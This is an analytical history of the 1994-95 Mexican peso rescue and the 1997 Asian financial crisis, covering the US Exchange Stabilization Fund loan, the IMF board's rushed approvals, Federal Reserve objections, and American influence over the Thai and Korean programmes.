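In mid-December 1994, 3,460 pesos were worth $1,000. By 30 January, the peso had fallen to 6.35 to the dollar. At that rate, and leaving interest aside, an investor who had lent Mexico 3,460 pesos by buying cetes would get back 3,460 pesos, now worth $545. An investor who had lent the same amount by buying tesobonos would get 6,350 pesos, still worth $1,000, so the government would have to pay an extra 2,890 pesos.

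Because the government carried this risk, it could borrow at a lower interest rate. At the end of November tesobonos paid 7.49 per cent and cetes paid 15.60 per cent, according to *The Mexican Peso Crisis*, an article Truman wrote in 1996 as head of the Federal Reserve's international finance staff. The stock of tesobonos grew from $3.1 billion at the end of March to $29.2 billion in December, and almost all of it fell due in 1995. On 19 December Mexico had $10.5 billion in reserves, enough to repay little more than a third of the tesobonos if investors stopped renewing them.

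American officials saw part of the danger. According to *Mexico's Financial Crisis* (1996), a General Accounting Office review for Congress, their analysts thought by the autumn of 1994 that the peso was 5 to 20 per cent overvalued, and senior officials told Mexico privately in October and November that its policy was risky. They gave no public warning for fear of triggering capital flight, and they did not expect a devaluation to bring Mexico close to default. IMF staff knew less. They had last sent a full mission in December 1993, their latest figures for Mexico's reserves dated from mid-October, and Mexican officials talked more freely to the US Treasury than to them.

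### Mexico tries to avoid the IMF

On 19 December 1994 rebels seized several towns in the southern state of Chiapas, and investors sold Mexican shares and bonds. The government had promised to consult business and labour leaders before changing the exchange-rate system, so that evening the finance minister, Jaime Serra Puche, asked them to accept a floating peso. They refused, and the two sides settled on a devaluation of 15 per cent the next morning. Much of the money that left Mexico over the following days apparently belonged to Mexicans, and people who had heard about the meeting probably moved theirs first.

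The US Treasury knew about the plan that night. Stanley Fischer, Camdessus's deputy, found out at about 11 pm, when a Treasury official mentioned it during a call about the Middle East.

The new exchange rate lasted two days. The central bank spent half of its remaining reserves defending it, according to McNamara, Rhee and Metrick in *Restructuring and Forgiveness in Financial Crises A*. On 22 December Mexico let the peso float, and it fell to 4.8 to the dollar.

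Serra and the governor of the central bank spent 26 December at the Treasury and the Federal Reserve asking for help. They reached the IMF at 9:30 p.m. Fischer urged them to request a loan, but they declined. Mexico had joined the OECD, the club of rich countries, that May, and its free-trade agreement with the United States and Canada had taken effect in January. Borrowing from the IMF would have looked like a return to the 1980s. Lawrence Summers, who ran international policy at the Treasury, also believed the existing swap lines would be enough.

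For the first two weeks, both Mexico and the Treasury wanted to settle the matter without an IMF loan, while the IMF's managers asked to take part. But neither government had the money ready. An $18 billion package in early January, mostly central bank credits, failed to stop the selling, and Mexico's officials calculated that $40 billion to $50 billion of external debt would soon fall due. No government, including the American one, would lend on that scale without the IMF's written assurance that Mexico's policies were sound, and Camdessus would not give it unless Mexico accepted a programme. On 6 January, after the peso had lost 40 per cent of its value, the new finance minister, Guillermo Ortiz, asked the IMF for a loan.

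The American outside option was therefore weaker than it had looked in December, because the United States could lend alone but was unwilling to lend enough.

### The guarantee plan

On 12 January President Clinton proposed that the United States guarantee up to $40 billion of new private loans to Mexico. Private lenders would supply the money, the US government would repay the principal if Mexico did not, and Mexico would pay a fee for the guarantee. The plan needed approval from Congress.

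The size of the plan was partly due to chance. A few days earlier, Fischer and Summers had thought $25 billion would be enough. Then Senator Alfonse D'Amato, the Senate Banking Committee chairman who soon became one of the rescue's loudest critics, suggested $40 billion, about the amount of Mexico's very short-term external debt. Once the number was public, officials thought any smaller package would look like a retreat.

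The leaders of both parties backed the plan, but many of their members did not. At a House hearing on 25 January, several of them accused Robert Rubin, the new Treasury Secretary, of bailing out Wall Street with taxpayers' money.

The IMF was meanwhile working on its own loan. Camdessus had flown secretly to Mexico City on 11 January and promised President Ernesto Zedillo an "extraordinary effort" if Mexico tightened its budget. Two weeks of negotiation produced a request for $7.8 billion over 18 months, or 300 per cent of Mexico's quota. The request was ready on 26 January, but the Board could not take it up until 1 February, because the staff report first had to go to member governments by telex or fax. Camdessus complained to the directors that they were handling the first financial crisis of the twenty-first century with the techniques of the nineteenth.

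On Saturday 28 January Ortiz told Rubin that Mexico could not make the next week's payments without immediate help. Rubin and the President discussed what to do if Congress refused. The best alternative seemed to be the ESF, which a Republican senator, Robert Bennett, had suggested earlier that month. On Sunday Summers told the other six G7 countries, in vague terms, that he was considering alternatives. They understood him to promise to consult them before choosing one.

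### From midnight to midnight

The decision itself took about two days:

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| Monday 30 January, evening | The Speaker of the House, Newt Gingrich, tells the White House that the guarantee plan would lose a vote |
| About midnight | Clinton agrees to lend Mexico $20 billion through the ESF |
| Tuesday 31 January, 1 am | Summers telephones Fischer. Truman asks the head of the BIS to double its $5 billion loan |
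| Just before 6 am | Fischer wakes Camdessus |
| 7 am | Camdessus tells Rubin that he will ask the Board for $17.8 billion instead of $7.8 billion |
| 9 am | The IMF's directors hear of the larger loan |
| 11.15 am | Clinton and the IMF announce the package |
| 1.30 pm | The FOMC begins a two-day meeting |
| Wednesday 1 February, midday | Directors receive the revised staff report |
| 11.30 pm | The Board meeting ends, with the loan approved |

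The ESF could safely spare $20 billion, half of what the guarantees would have covered. Fischer begged Summers to delay the announcement until they had found more money, because traders would attack the peso as soon as they saw the smaller figure. Summers answered that the New York markets would open at 9.30 and that Rubin was due before a congressional committee at 10.

Camdessus filled the gap with $10 billion from the IMF. Rubin, the American Treasury Secretary, learned of the plan two hours before the directors who would vote on it. When he asked whether Camdessus could deliver so large a loan, Camdessus replied that the Board would have to approve it if it wanted to keep him as managing director.

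Several directors were angry when they met at nine, especially Huw Evans of Britain and Stefan Schoenberg of Germany. They thought Camdessus had committed the IMF after talking only to the Americans. He answered that he had promised only to bring them a proposal, and asked whether anyone thought he had a real choice. Nobody objected further to an announcement, provided that the Board still took a formal decision the next day.

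### The vote of 1 February

The IMF loan came to 688 per cent of Mexico's quota over 18 months. The normal limits were 100 per cent a year and 300 per cent in total, though the IMF could exceed them in exceptional circumstances. Its largest previous commitment to any country had been $5.8 billion, to India in 1981. Mexico also still owed $3.8 billion from an earlier programme.

Directors normally have three weeks to study a staff report, but on 1 February they had one afternoon. Camdessus had already moved the meeting to the afternoon so that they could consult their governments, and he moved it again, to the evening, because the revised report was late.

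When the meeting ended, seven European directors with about 32 per cent of the votes appeared to be against the loan. Five of them, representing Britain, Germany, and the groups of countries led by the Netherlands, Switzerland and Norway, asked the Board to record them as abstaining. The French director's deputy conveyed his government's concerns but had orders not to object formally. The Belgian director's deputy asked to abstain, then withdrew the request on his finance minister's instructions.

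The abstentions did not affect the result, because approval needed only a majority of the votes cast. During the evening, however, some directors wondered whether a loan of this size needed 70 per cent of all votes. If it had, and all seven had abstained, the remaining members' votes, about 68 per cent of the total, would not have been enough to approve it.

The Europeans thought the loan was so large that it put the IMF's money at risk, and they disliked rescuing private investors. But according to the IMF's history, their protest was mainly about procedure. The German government was especially upset that Summers had dropped the guarantee plan without the consultation it expected, which left the IMF to make up the difference. Three days later the G7 finance ministers, including those from Germany and Britain, endorsed the loan unanimously.

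The directors had also been arguing since 12 January about whom the rescue was for. Camdessus said that a collapse in Mexico could spread to other countries. Most of the Europeans doubted it, and Schoenberg added that if Argentina was in danger, the IMF should lend to Argentina. The IMF's own research staff expected only modest effects on growth in the United States and most of Latin America. But Argentina was suffering a run on its banks, and neither Argentine nor Brazilian companies could sell new shares abroad in the first quarter of 1995. In April the IMF did lend more to Argentina, in addition to its loan to Mexico.

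The American stake was easier to see. US officials said 700,000 jobs depended on exports to Mexico, and the Treasury estimated that a collapse could raise illegal immigration by up to 30 per cent a year. By Truman's figures, the nine largest American banks had claims on Mexico equal to 15 per cent of their capital, down from half at the time of the 1982 rescue. The 1995 rescue therefore fits awkwardly with McDowell's view that the United States lends directly mainly to protect its financial system. Trade and immigration seem to explain more of it, unless one counts the pension and mutual funds that had bought Mexican securities as part of that system. The Europeans had reason to suspect that they were helping to pay for an American problem.

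### Bypass, override or both

The ESF loan bypassed the IMF in one respect, because the United States chose the amount and terms without a vote by the IMF's Board, and the other members learned of them afterwards. But Mexico could draw the American money only while it kept to its IMF programme, so the Treasury still relied on the IMF to set and check most of the conditions.

The IMF loan fits the definition of an override better. The Board's rules allowed an exception to the lending limits, and a majority approved this one. But the managing director undermined the Board's deliberation by publicly announcing the loan's size before the directors had a report to read. The directors could still vote no, but after the announcement a refusal might have caused the default they were trying to prevent, and they would have been held responsible for the consequences.

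It is harder to say whether the United States was responsible for the larger loan. Many accounts attribute it to American urging, as did most European officials at the time. Clinton encouraged this view when he announced the package, saying that he had worked with other countries to prepare it. That afternoon Rubin told reporters that the IMF had increased its share because of Summers's work the night before. But according to the IMF's history, which draws on internal documents and interviews, Camdessus thought of the extra $10 billion himself on Tuesday morning and did not consult any American official first.

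The IMF had some interest in an official history that showed it running its own affairs, and Rubin had an interest in impressing Congress. The details of the calls favour the IMF's version, because Rubin reportedly reacted to the offer with disbelief, which would be odd if his own deputy had arranged it. But the Treasury could put pressure on Camdessus without making a request. It halved its own contribution and insisted on an announcement that morning, which left him to choose between finding $10 billion and risking a collapse. This is close to what Stone means by structural power, except that the United States got more out of the IMF by offering less itself, probably without planning to.

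A few weeks later the United States was pressing the IMF openly. Camdessus had promised the extra money only as a backstop. He asked 32 central banks outside the G10, the group of rich countries that already supplied the BIS loan, to lend Mexico up to $10 billion, and the IMF would cover any shortfall. None of the early replies was positive. On 21 February, hours before he was due to sign the American loan, Rubin telephoned Camdessus and threatened to cancel it unless the IMF provided the full $17.8 billion. He then made the dispute public at the signing ceremony. The IMF's Board discussed withdrawing the $10 billion but decided to let its commitment stand.

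Mexico was days from default and the Board's normal timetable was too slow, which is the obvious defence of the rush. But the directors had only hours because others had used up six weeks. Mexico had spent more than two of those weeks refusing to ask for help, and the Clinton administration had spent nearly three on a plan that Congress would not pass. Mexico also had no immediate use for the extra $10 billion, since it could not draw any of it before a review at the end of June. The markets needed to see a large figure on 31 January. The Board could have approved the $7.8 billion on 1 February as planned and debated the rest for a month, although announcing this would have reassured the markets much less.

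### What Mexico was promised and what it got

The GAO puts the whole package at $48.8 billion. Little more than half of it ever reached Mexico:

| Source | Pledged ($ billion) | Drawn by the end of 1995 ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|
| US Treasury and Federal Reserve | 20.0 | 13.5 |
| IMF | 17.8 | 12.9 |
| Central banks through the BIS | 10.0 | 0 |
| Canada | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| Total | 48.8 | 26.6 |

(The IMF's history gives a lower American figure, $12.5 billion. The difference may be $1 billion that Mexico repaid in March on its swap lines with the Treasury and the Federal Reserve.)

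Mexico could never use the BIS loan, because the central banks required it to put up liquid collateral worth as much as it borrowed. The IMF's staff did not fully understand this until the *Financial Times* reported it on 16 February, two weeks after the Board had voted on the package. Officials were describing the package as worth $50 billion, but the true figure was nearer $40 billion.

American support could take three forms. Mexico could use short-term swaps of up to 90 days, renewable for up to a year, at the interest rate on US Treasury bills. It could use medium-term swaps of up to five years, at the Treasury bill rate plus a premium of at least 2.25 percentage points, which rose as Mexico borrowed more. Or the United States could guarantee Mexican bonds for up to ten years. Mexico never used the guarantees, which were expensive. The fee on $8 billion of bonds could have come to about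 $1.9 billion.

Mexico paid 10.16 per cent a year on the medium-term US money it drew in April and May, while IMF money cost about 5 per cent plus small fees. The Treasury wanted Mexico to return to private lenders as soon as it could, and the higher rate gave Mexico a reason to do so.

The medium-term swaps also gave the United States some protection against a falling peso, because Mexico had to deposit more pesos each quarter if the currency had fallen. If Mexico borrowed $1 billion at 6 pesos to the dollar, it deposited 6 billion pesos, and if the peso then fell to 7.5 it had to deposit another 1.5 billion. This restored the deposit's dollar value at the current exchange rate, though pesos were still poor collateral in a default.

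The stronger security was Mexico's revenue from oil exports. Foreign customers of Pemex, the state oil company, paid through a bank in New York, which passed the money to the Bank of Mexico's account at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. Mexico could withdraw the money freely, several times a day, as long as it paid its debts. If it missed a payment, the United States could take the money coming into the account.

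Treasury officials said the oil agreement gave a high degree of assurance that Mexico would repay. The GAO disagreed, because the account held at most a day's receipts, about $25 million to $30 million. At that rate, collecting the $11.8 billion outstanding in December 1995 would have taken more than a year and a half, and would have worked only if Pemex kept selling to the same customers. The GAO thought the agreement was more useful as a deterrent to default, since no Mexican government would want to be seen losing its oil income to Washington. Some IMF officials worried that the agreement gave the United States first call on a large part of Mexico's dollars, although borrowers by custom repay the IMF before other creditors.

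### Was the ESF loan legal?

Because the loans would run for more than six months, the President had to tell Congress that "unique or emergency circumstances" required them. Clinton made that finding on 31 January and sent it to Congress on 9 March, shortly before the first medium-term money went out. In his message, published by the White House as *The Mexican Financial Crisis* (1995), he argued that the crisis had destabilised the peso, with consequences for the whole exchange-rate system, and that it was too sudden and too large for short-term loans to solve. The Treasury's general counsel had concluded on 21 February that the loan was lawful, and the Justice Department agreed on 2 March.

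The GAO reviewed both opinions for Congress and found "no basis to disagree". It held that the fund's broad powers cover swaps and guarantees, and noted that the Treasury had used it for guarantees three times since 1982. It also explained that the requirement for an assured source of repayment was Treasury policy and not in the statute, contrary to a common belief that Hoskins and Coons shared.

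The GAO's endorsement was narrow because the statute makes the Secretary's decisions final and bars any other officer of the government from reviewing them. The GAO therefore had to decide only whether the Secretary had the discretion to conclude that the loan served exchange-rate stability, not whether he was right.

The case against the loan on that second question was serious. The loan's stated purpose was to help Mexico redeem and refinance short-term debt. Paying bondholders may steady a currency, but the same argument could justify almost any help to a government in trouble, so accepting it would leave very little outside the fund's permitted purpose. The length of the loans raised a similar problem, because the ESF had never before lent for more than a year. Five-year swaps and ten-year guarantees look more like foreign aid or a development loan, which Congress normally has to fund.

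The political objection was simpler. Clinton had asked Congress to approve loan guarantees, found that it would not, and used the ESF, which did not require its approval. At a hearing of the U.S. Senate (1995) on 22 February, one senator attacked his "unilateral decision" to bail out a mismanaged government and global speculators. In Clinton's defence, Congress never voted the guarantees down, and its leaders from both parties signed a statement with him on 31 January calling the use of the ESF necessary and appropriate. But the same leaders had backed the guarantees and been unable to win their members' support.

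The administration probably had the better statutory argument because Congress had written such a permissive law, so the episode gives more reason to criticize the law than the lawyers who interpreted it.

### The Federal Reserve's doubts

The ESF loan also depended on the Federal Reserve. The FOMC was to enlarge its own swap line with Mexico to $6 billion, which counted towards the American $20 billion. The Treasury promised to cover any drawing still unpaid after 12 months. That year's higher warehousing limit also let the ESF raise more dollars from the Federal Reserve.

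According to the Federal Reserve's *Minutes of the Federal Open Market Committee* (1995), the committee met at 1.30 pm on 31 January and again the next morning. Clinton had announced the package just over two hours before the first session. Like the IMF's directors, the committee was legally free to refuse its part, but refusing would have been about as awkward for it as for them.

Federal Reserve chairman Alan Greenspan supported the rescue and thought it had to be "massive and fast". Alfred Broaddus, president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond, did not support it. He accepted that the plan was formally legal, but called it "by any reasonable definition in substance a fiscal action, not a monetary policy action" and "a raid on our independence". Money, Banking and Financial Markets' *The FIMA Cap and the Fed's Balance Sheet* (2026) quotes Broaddus from the transcript.

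The distinction matters because a central bank can create money without anyone's approval. Governments usually allow this on the understanding that it will use the power to manage prices and protect the banking system, while elected politicians decide whom to subsidise or lend to. If the Treasury can obtain newly created dollars for a loan that Congress has declined to support, it can use the central bank to bypass the legislature. The Treasury's promise to cover losses protected the Federal Reserve's balance sheet but did not answer Broaddus's objection. If anything, it supported the objection by treating the swap line as part of a Treasury loan.

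The reply is that a default in Mexico could have disrupted American markets, which are the Federal Reserve's business, and that the Fed had lent to Mexico through swaps for nearly thirty years. Those swaps, however, were normally short-term credits between central banks. Broaddus objected to "the whole package", but he had no vote because he was a bank president who was neither a member of the committee nor an alternate that year. The committee agreed to the larger swap line.

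### Recovery, repayment and moral hazard

The crisis continued after the announcement. The peso kept falling through February, even after Mexico and the United States signed their agreement. For two weeks Rubin and Summers believed the rescue would fail. Summers offered to resign, and Rubin considered backing out of the loan.

Ortiz's announcement of a harsher economic plan on 9 March was the turning point. The plan raised value-added tax from 10 to 15 per cent, immediately increased electricity prices by a fifth, and cut public spending. The peso, which had fallen to 7.85 to the dollar on a rumour that the government would stop people from exchanging it, rose by 18 per cent on 10 March. A few days later the Treasury paid out its first $3 billion of medium-term money. The timing suggests that official loans alone were not enough to restore confidence, although without them Mexico might well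 have defaulted before it could announce a new plan.

Mexicans suffered heavily from the adjustment. Interest rates on short-term peso debt reached about 83 per cent in March. Output in the third quarter of 1995 was 9.6 per cent lower than a year earlier, and unemployment peaked at 8 per cent in August. By September about 27 per cent of bank loans were going unpaid by American accounting standards. Growth then returned and averaged 6 per cent a year through 1997.

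Mexico finished repaying the United States in January 1997, ahead of schedule, partly to escape the high interest and get its oil revenues out of the New York account. It repaid the IMF in full in August 2000. Greenspan put the American profit at $500 million. Mexico had paid the Treasury and the Federal Reserve almost that much in interest by the end of 1995, with another $242 million due two days later, so his figure presumably subtracts what the money cost the government. The profit shows that the loan turned out well, but not that the interest rate was high enough for the risk, which looked very different to Rubin in late February.

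The most lasting criticism concerned moral hazard, people's tendency to take more risk when they expect somebody else to bear the loss. Tesobonos had paid investors more than US Treasury bills did, and Mexico then used the official loans to repay them in full. Critics argued that investors would lend even more carelessly to the next country, making another crisis more likely.

Part of this charge is too broad because, as Truman pointed out, many investors did lose money. Mexican shares fell by two-thirds in dollar terms between 19 December and 9 March and were still down by a third in January 1996. Investors who held cetes to maturity also lost money in dollar terms. The rescue protected the holders of one kind of debt, though that debt had made Mexico so vulnerable.

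It is unclear whether investors bought tesobonos because they expected a rescue. At the end of November 1994, tesobonos paid only 1.77 percentage points more than US Treasury bills, although Mexico already owed more on them than it held in reserves. Truman noted that the United States had repeatedly come to Mexico's aid since 1976, which may have led investors to see Mexico as a special case. But they may also have failed to see that tesobonos were a claim on reserves Mexico did not have, or each may have expected to sell before the others. The low interest rate is consistent with all three explanations, and the last two would have produced the same crisis even if nobody had expected a rescue.

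Officials defended the rescue mainly by arguing that letting tesobono holders take losses would have caused a disorderly default, with much of the harm falling on Mexicans who had never owned tesobonos. Mexico's creditors were now mostly scattered investors instead of banks, and there was no procedure for sharing losses among them.

Truman also argued that investors would be wrong to count on another rescue, because the sums needed had turned out far larger than anyone had imagined in 1994 and the next rescue would probably need more than governments could or would raise. This reply works only if investors believe it. They had just watched officials raise nearly $50 billion in one night, at least on paper, so a forecast that the same officials would not do it again was hard to believe. A crisis in Asia tested that forecast within two years.

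## 1995–2002: Limits after Mexico and control of the IMF in Asia

Thailand ran out of dollars less than six months after Mexico finished repaying the United States. By then Congress had made it harder for the Treasury to lend on its own, and the IMF had prepared to lend more money faster. In the Asian rescues of 1997 the United States lent almost nothing directly, but it strongly influenced what the IMF did.

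### The D'Amato amendment

Senator D'Amato, whose suggestion had set the size of the failed guarantee plan for Mexico, had Congress attach limits on the ESF to a spending law. They covered the fiscal years ending in September 1996 and September 1997. The Congressional Research Service's *The Exchange Stabilization Fund of the U.S. Treasury Department* sets out the terms:

| Loan to a foreign government | What the limits required |
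|---|---|
| Up to 60 days | Nothing new |
| More than 60 days | The President certifies that the loan has no projected cost and an assured source of repayment |
| More than $1 billion for more than 180 days | In addition, Congress passes an Act, or the President certifies that the crisis threatens American interests or the international financial system |

Congress could cancel a certificate of the last kind within 30 days, but only by a resolution that the President could veto. A president with the support of a third of either house could therefore still lend as much as the fund held. The amendment mostly made such loans politically harder, because the President would have had to sign a statement that a foreign crisis threatened the country, and Congress could then debate it for a month while investors decided whether to count on the loan.

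The limits expired on 30 September 1997. Members of Congress introduced seven bills on the fund in 1997–98, but none reached a floor vote. In July 1998 the House rejected a cap of $250 million per loan by 226 votes to 195. That November the Treasury promised Brazil $5 billion from the fund.

### Faster procedures, better data and more money

According to the IMF's official history, the European directors who abstained in the vote on Mexico's loan had wanted proper procedures the next time. In September 1995 the IMF adopted the Emergency Financing Mechanism. Under it, management warns the Board early that a request is coming, and directors can vote within days of receiving the staff report instead of after the usual three weeks. This gave quick approvals an authorized, predictable procedure, but directors gained no more influence over the terms, which management still settled before directors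 saw the report.

The IMF also tried to get better figures by setting up the Special Data Dissemination Standard in 1996, a voluntary scheme in which countries that borrow on international markets promise to publish key statistics on a fixed schedule. The first version let a central bank report its total reserves without saying how much of them it had already promised to others. Thailand and Korea both had large hidden commitments of this kind in 1997, and the IMF tightened the standard in 1999.

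The third change was the New Arrangements to Borrow, which the IMF's Board approved in January 1997. Under them, 25 governments and central banks would lend the IMF up to 34 billion SDRs, then roughly $47 billion, if its own resources ran short. This added to the credit that ten rich countries had provided since 1962. Congress had to fund the American share, and the Clinton administration asked it for $3.4 billion. According to the Heritage Foundation's *IMF Reform?*, Congress tied the money to restrictions on groups that lobbied abroad for abortion rights, the administration refused them, and no IMF funding passed in 1997. The arrangements took effect only in November 1998, after the worst of the Asian crisis.

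### Thailand: American conditions without an American loan

Thailand's central bank defended the baht in early 1997 partly by selling dollars for delivery months later. The sales did not reduce its published reserves until the dollars fell due, so the bank could commit almost everything it had without anyone noticing. On 2 July it let the baht float. Thai officials asked Japan and China for loans, but no government would lend without an IMF programme, and Thailand requested one at the end of July.

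The IMF offered close to $4 billion, about five times Thailand's quota. At a meeting in Tokyo on 11 August, Japan promised another $4 billion, and six other central banks in the region together promised $5 billion. The United States encouraged others to contribute but lent nothing itself.

The IMF's history of the Asian crisis attributes this partly to the D'Amato limits. The limits can't be the whole explanation, because the law still allowed a loan of any size for up to 180 days if the President certified that repayment was assured, and $1 billion for longer, more than the average pledge of the six central banks. The President could also have certified that the crisis was a threat. The limits expired six weeks after the IMF's Board approved the programme, and the Treasury still did not lend. Mexico remained the ESF's only borrower from 1995 until at least September 1999, according to the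 Congressional Research Service.

The politics behind the limits mattered more than their wording. The administration needed a Republican Congress to approve an increase in IMF quotas and the New Arrangements to Borrow, and it did not want to endanger either to help Thailand. Clinton later regretted not making "at least a modest contribution" and called the decision an error. McDowell's explanation, that the United States lends directly when its own financial system is in danger, would also predict this result, because Thailand's largest foreign creditors were Japanese banks.

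American officials nonetheless shaped the programme. IMF staff disagreed bitterly over whether Thailand should guarantee its banks' depositors and creditors, and the guarantee went ahead only because the US Treasury strongly favoured it. Summers, by then deputy secretary, also insisted that Thailand disclose how many dollars it had promised to deliver. IMF staff feared that this would cause a panic, but Fischer reluctantly agreed because Summers had implied that American support for the programme depended on it.

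On 21 August Thailand revealed commitments of $23.4 billion, while the whole rescue package was a little over $17 billion. Investors could see that the money might not be enough, and the baht kept falling. Summers had argued that the markets already had a fair idea of the problem, and he was probably right that nobody could have hidden it for long. But officials had set the size of the package expecting the figure to stay secret, and the United States changed that assumption without adding money to make up for it.

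### Japan's proposal for an Asian Monetary Fund

The Tokyo meeting had shown that Asian governments could raise billions for a neighbour without the United States. In September 1997, around the annual meetings of the IMF and World Bank in Hong Kong, Japan proposed making the arrangement permanent. According to GlobalCapital's *Point counterpoint*, Eisuke Sakakibara, Japan's vice finance minister for international affairs, wanted a $100 billion Asian Monetary Fund that would work alongside the IMF. The plan excluded the United States. In Nikkei Asian Review's *Looking back at the 'Asian IMF' concept* (2017), Sakakibara said he thought the IMF "didn't know Asia" and that its remedies would probably do great damage there.

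The United States and the IMF opposed the plan. According to Business Standard, they argued that a second fund would be unnecessary and would weaken the IMF's supervision by diluting its loan conditions. Their argument about conditions depends on borrowers choosing the lender that asks for less, which would force each lender to relax its terms or lose influence. Writing about twenty years later, Nellor considers the American position arguably reasonable at that early stage, because Asian finance officials were still in denial about the crisis.

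Japan's conduct is evidence against the fear that a regional fund would have lent too easily. It had refused to lend to Thailand without an IMF programme, and it refused Korea on the same ground two months later. Japan might have been equally careful as the fund's largest contributor. But a fund run by several governments that expected to borrow from it might have lent more freely, and Japan had not worked out the rules in enough detail to settle the question.

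The United States used persuasion to oppose the plan for an Asian monetary fund. Nellor calls this a veto, but no vote took place, and the United States would not have had a vote in a fund it did not belong to. GlobalCapital says that Summers effectively blocked the fund, and Japan could not find enough support in Asia to go ahead against him. China was reluctant. In ISIS Focus' *The Case For and Against an Asian Monetary Fund* (2003), Sakakibara called the failure to consult China fully Japan's biggest mistake, and said that Australia's support had mattered too, though less. American opposition might not have been enough if Japan and China had agreed.

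The episode fits Stone's theory of informal governance in a way that his examples of rescues do not, because a regional fund would have given Asian countries their own outside option, and American influence inside the IMF depends partly on other members not having one. American officials did not give this reason, and a sincere worry about loan conditions would also have led them to oppose the fund.

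At a meeting in Manila on 19 November, finance officials from Asia, the United States and elsewhere agreed on a substitute, the Manila Framework. Governments could add money to an IMF programme when the IMF's was not enough, but they would not have a separate institution. (Asian governments built a regional fund later.) Korea became the first test within two weeks.

### Korea asks for help

Korean banks had borrowed dollars for a few months at a time and lent them to Korean companies for longer. When foreign banks stopped renewing the loans in the autumn of 1997, the Bank of Korea had to supply the dollars. But it had placed much of its reserves with those Korean banks' overseas branches, which had committed the money to their own debts.

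Like Mexico in 1994, Korea had just joined the OECD and wanted to avoid the IMF. Japan would not open a swap line without an IMF programme. The D'Amato limits had lapsed, so the US Treasury was free to lend, but it refused. The Mexican loan had been a political ordeal, and Korean companies competed with American ones. Most American officials also thought that Korea could manage alone and that a bailout would encourage reckless lending. On 21 November Korea announced that it would ask the IMF for help.

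An IMF team led by Hubert Neiss, the head of its Asian department, reached Seoul on 26 November and found that Korea could use no more than $9 billion of its $24 billion in reserves. Debt of $15 billion would fall due by the end of December, and foreign banks were renewing at most 30 per cent of what came due. At that rate Korea would have to repay at least $10.5 billion, more than its usable reserves.

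On the same day, the G7's finance deputies, the officials just below their ministers, met in an airline lounge at Kennedy Airport in New York. Camdessus told them that Korea would default if the talks failed. The deputies considered a bridging loan, extra money to back up the IMF's, and joint pressure on private banks to keep lending. Some deputies favoured each idea, but others strongly opposed it, and the group turned down all three.

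### The Treasury's part in the conditions

On 27 November Clinton telephoned the Korean president to urge reforms, and Rubin sent a Treasury official, David Lipton, to Seoul. Lipton stayed in the same hotel as the IMF team and held his own meetings with the Korean government. According to the IMF's history, Neiss in effect had to negotiate with both governments, because he needed a programme that Korea would carry out and the United States would support. The Treasury wanted Korea to reform its financial system and open it to foreign capital, partly out of conviction and partly because American industries were lobbying for it.

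Pressure for a tough programme also came from inside the IMF. In his first draft, on 29 November, Neiss proposed a small rise in interest rates and modest reforms. Several department heads rejected it, and the chief economist, Michael Mussa, called it a "massive and unjustified bailout without adequate conditionality". The final programme included higher interest rates, the closure of insolvent banks, and permission for foreign banks to buy Korean ones.

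Critics in Korea blamed the United States for the IMF's condition that Korea open up to foreign banks, and Japan for the condition that it promise to end restrictions that kept out Japanese goods. In a 2003 review, the IMF's evaluation office found nothing in internal documents to support the charge that the IMF had included these measures *solely* because large shareholders demanded them. The staff had recommended both to Korea before the crisis. Former American officials told the reviewers that their only direct contribution had been a penalty interest rate on the central bank's dollar loans to Korean banks.

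This is useful but limited evidence against the idea that Washington dictated the programme. The staff had given Korea a long list of recommendations over the years, which Korea could ignore unless they became loan conditions. A shareholder could influence which ones did without proposing anything new. The evaluation office thought that the IMF should have asked for fewer reforms and left trade measures in particular to other organisations, since Korea had already promised them there. If these measures did little to stop the run on Korea's banks, they must have been included for another reason. The staff said they would show investors that the government was serious about reform. American and Japanese interests are another possible explanation, and both may be true.

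### The second line of defence

Fischer thought investors would need to see about $50 billion, somewhat more than the usable package for Mexico. By 2 December the large creditor governments had agreed to offer some money after all, as a "second line of defence" behind the IMF. The announced total came to $55 billion:

| Source | Announced ($ billion) |
|---|---|
| IMF | 21 |
| Second line of defence, from 12 countries | 20 |
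| World Bank | 10 |
| Asian Development Bank | 4 |
| Total | 55 |

The Board approved the IMF's share on 4 December, the day after directors received the staff report. It was 1,938 per cent of Korea's quota, nearly three times the percentage for the loan to Mexico that had angered the Europeans. Korea's quota was unusually small for its economy, which explains part of the difference.

The twelve governments had promised only to "consider" lending if unexpected trouble arose. At almost the last minute, IMF headquarters told the team in Seoul that it could not count the $20 billion as part of the programme. The staff made up the difference by raising the share of loans they expected foreign banks to renew from about 20 per cent to 80 per cent, according to the evaluation office. (The IMF's history gives 90 per cent.) With $15 billion due by the end of the year, moving from 20 to 80 per cent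 reduces the expected repayments from $12 billion to $3 billion. The team knew the new figure was unrealistic.

Although almost all the directors were sceptical, they approved a programme whose financing added up only with this figure included. The emergency procedure worked as designed, but the staff report obscured the fact that the IMF's largest shareholders had declined to commit the money the programme needed.

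Investors were not reassured, and the won lost 45 per cent against the dollar in the two weeks after the Board's vote. Euromoney's *Background to the negotiations* reports that senior Treasury officials had fully expected the announced package to let Korea borrow from the markets again immediately, but a bond issue by a Korean state bank failed in December. Korea never drew on the second line.

### The bank rollover at Christmas

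The alternative was to stop the banks from withdrawing their money. On 11 December Camdessus and Fischer asked the directors informally whether to press creditors to keep their loans in place. The German and Japanese directors and a few other Europeans were in favour, but most directors were not. IMF staff then drafted a plan for Korea to suspend repayments. Rubin and Greenspan opposed it because they feared that banks would stop lending to other developing economies. According to the IMF's history, their opposition made the debate inside the IMF moot, although most senior IMF officials agreed with the two men.

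Waiting gave foreign banks time to withdraw their money. Korean banks' short-term foreign debt fell by $16 billion in December, to $33 billion, while the IMF lent Korea $11 billion. In effect, much of the official money helped foreign banks get out. Euromoney's *Korea stares into the abyss* reports that the Treasury came to see this as the main obstacle to lending more, since taxpayers' money would flow straight out of Korea again.

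The decisions that ended the run took less than a week:

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 18 December | Kim Dae-jung wins Korea's presidential election |
| 19 December | A Korean envoy offers Summers reforms beyond the IMF's, in return for help with the banks |
| 22 December | Lipton meets Kim, who promises to do whatever is needed |
| 23 December | The G7 deputies agree by telephone to ask their countries' banks to renew loans |
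| 24 December | The G7 announces support, and thirteen governments promise $8 billion by early January |

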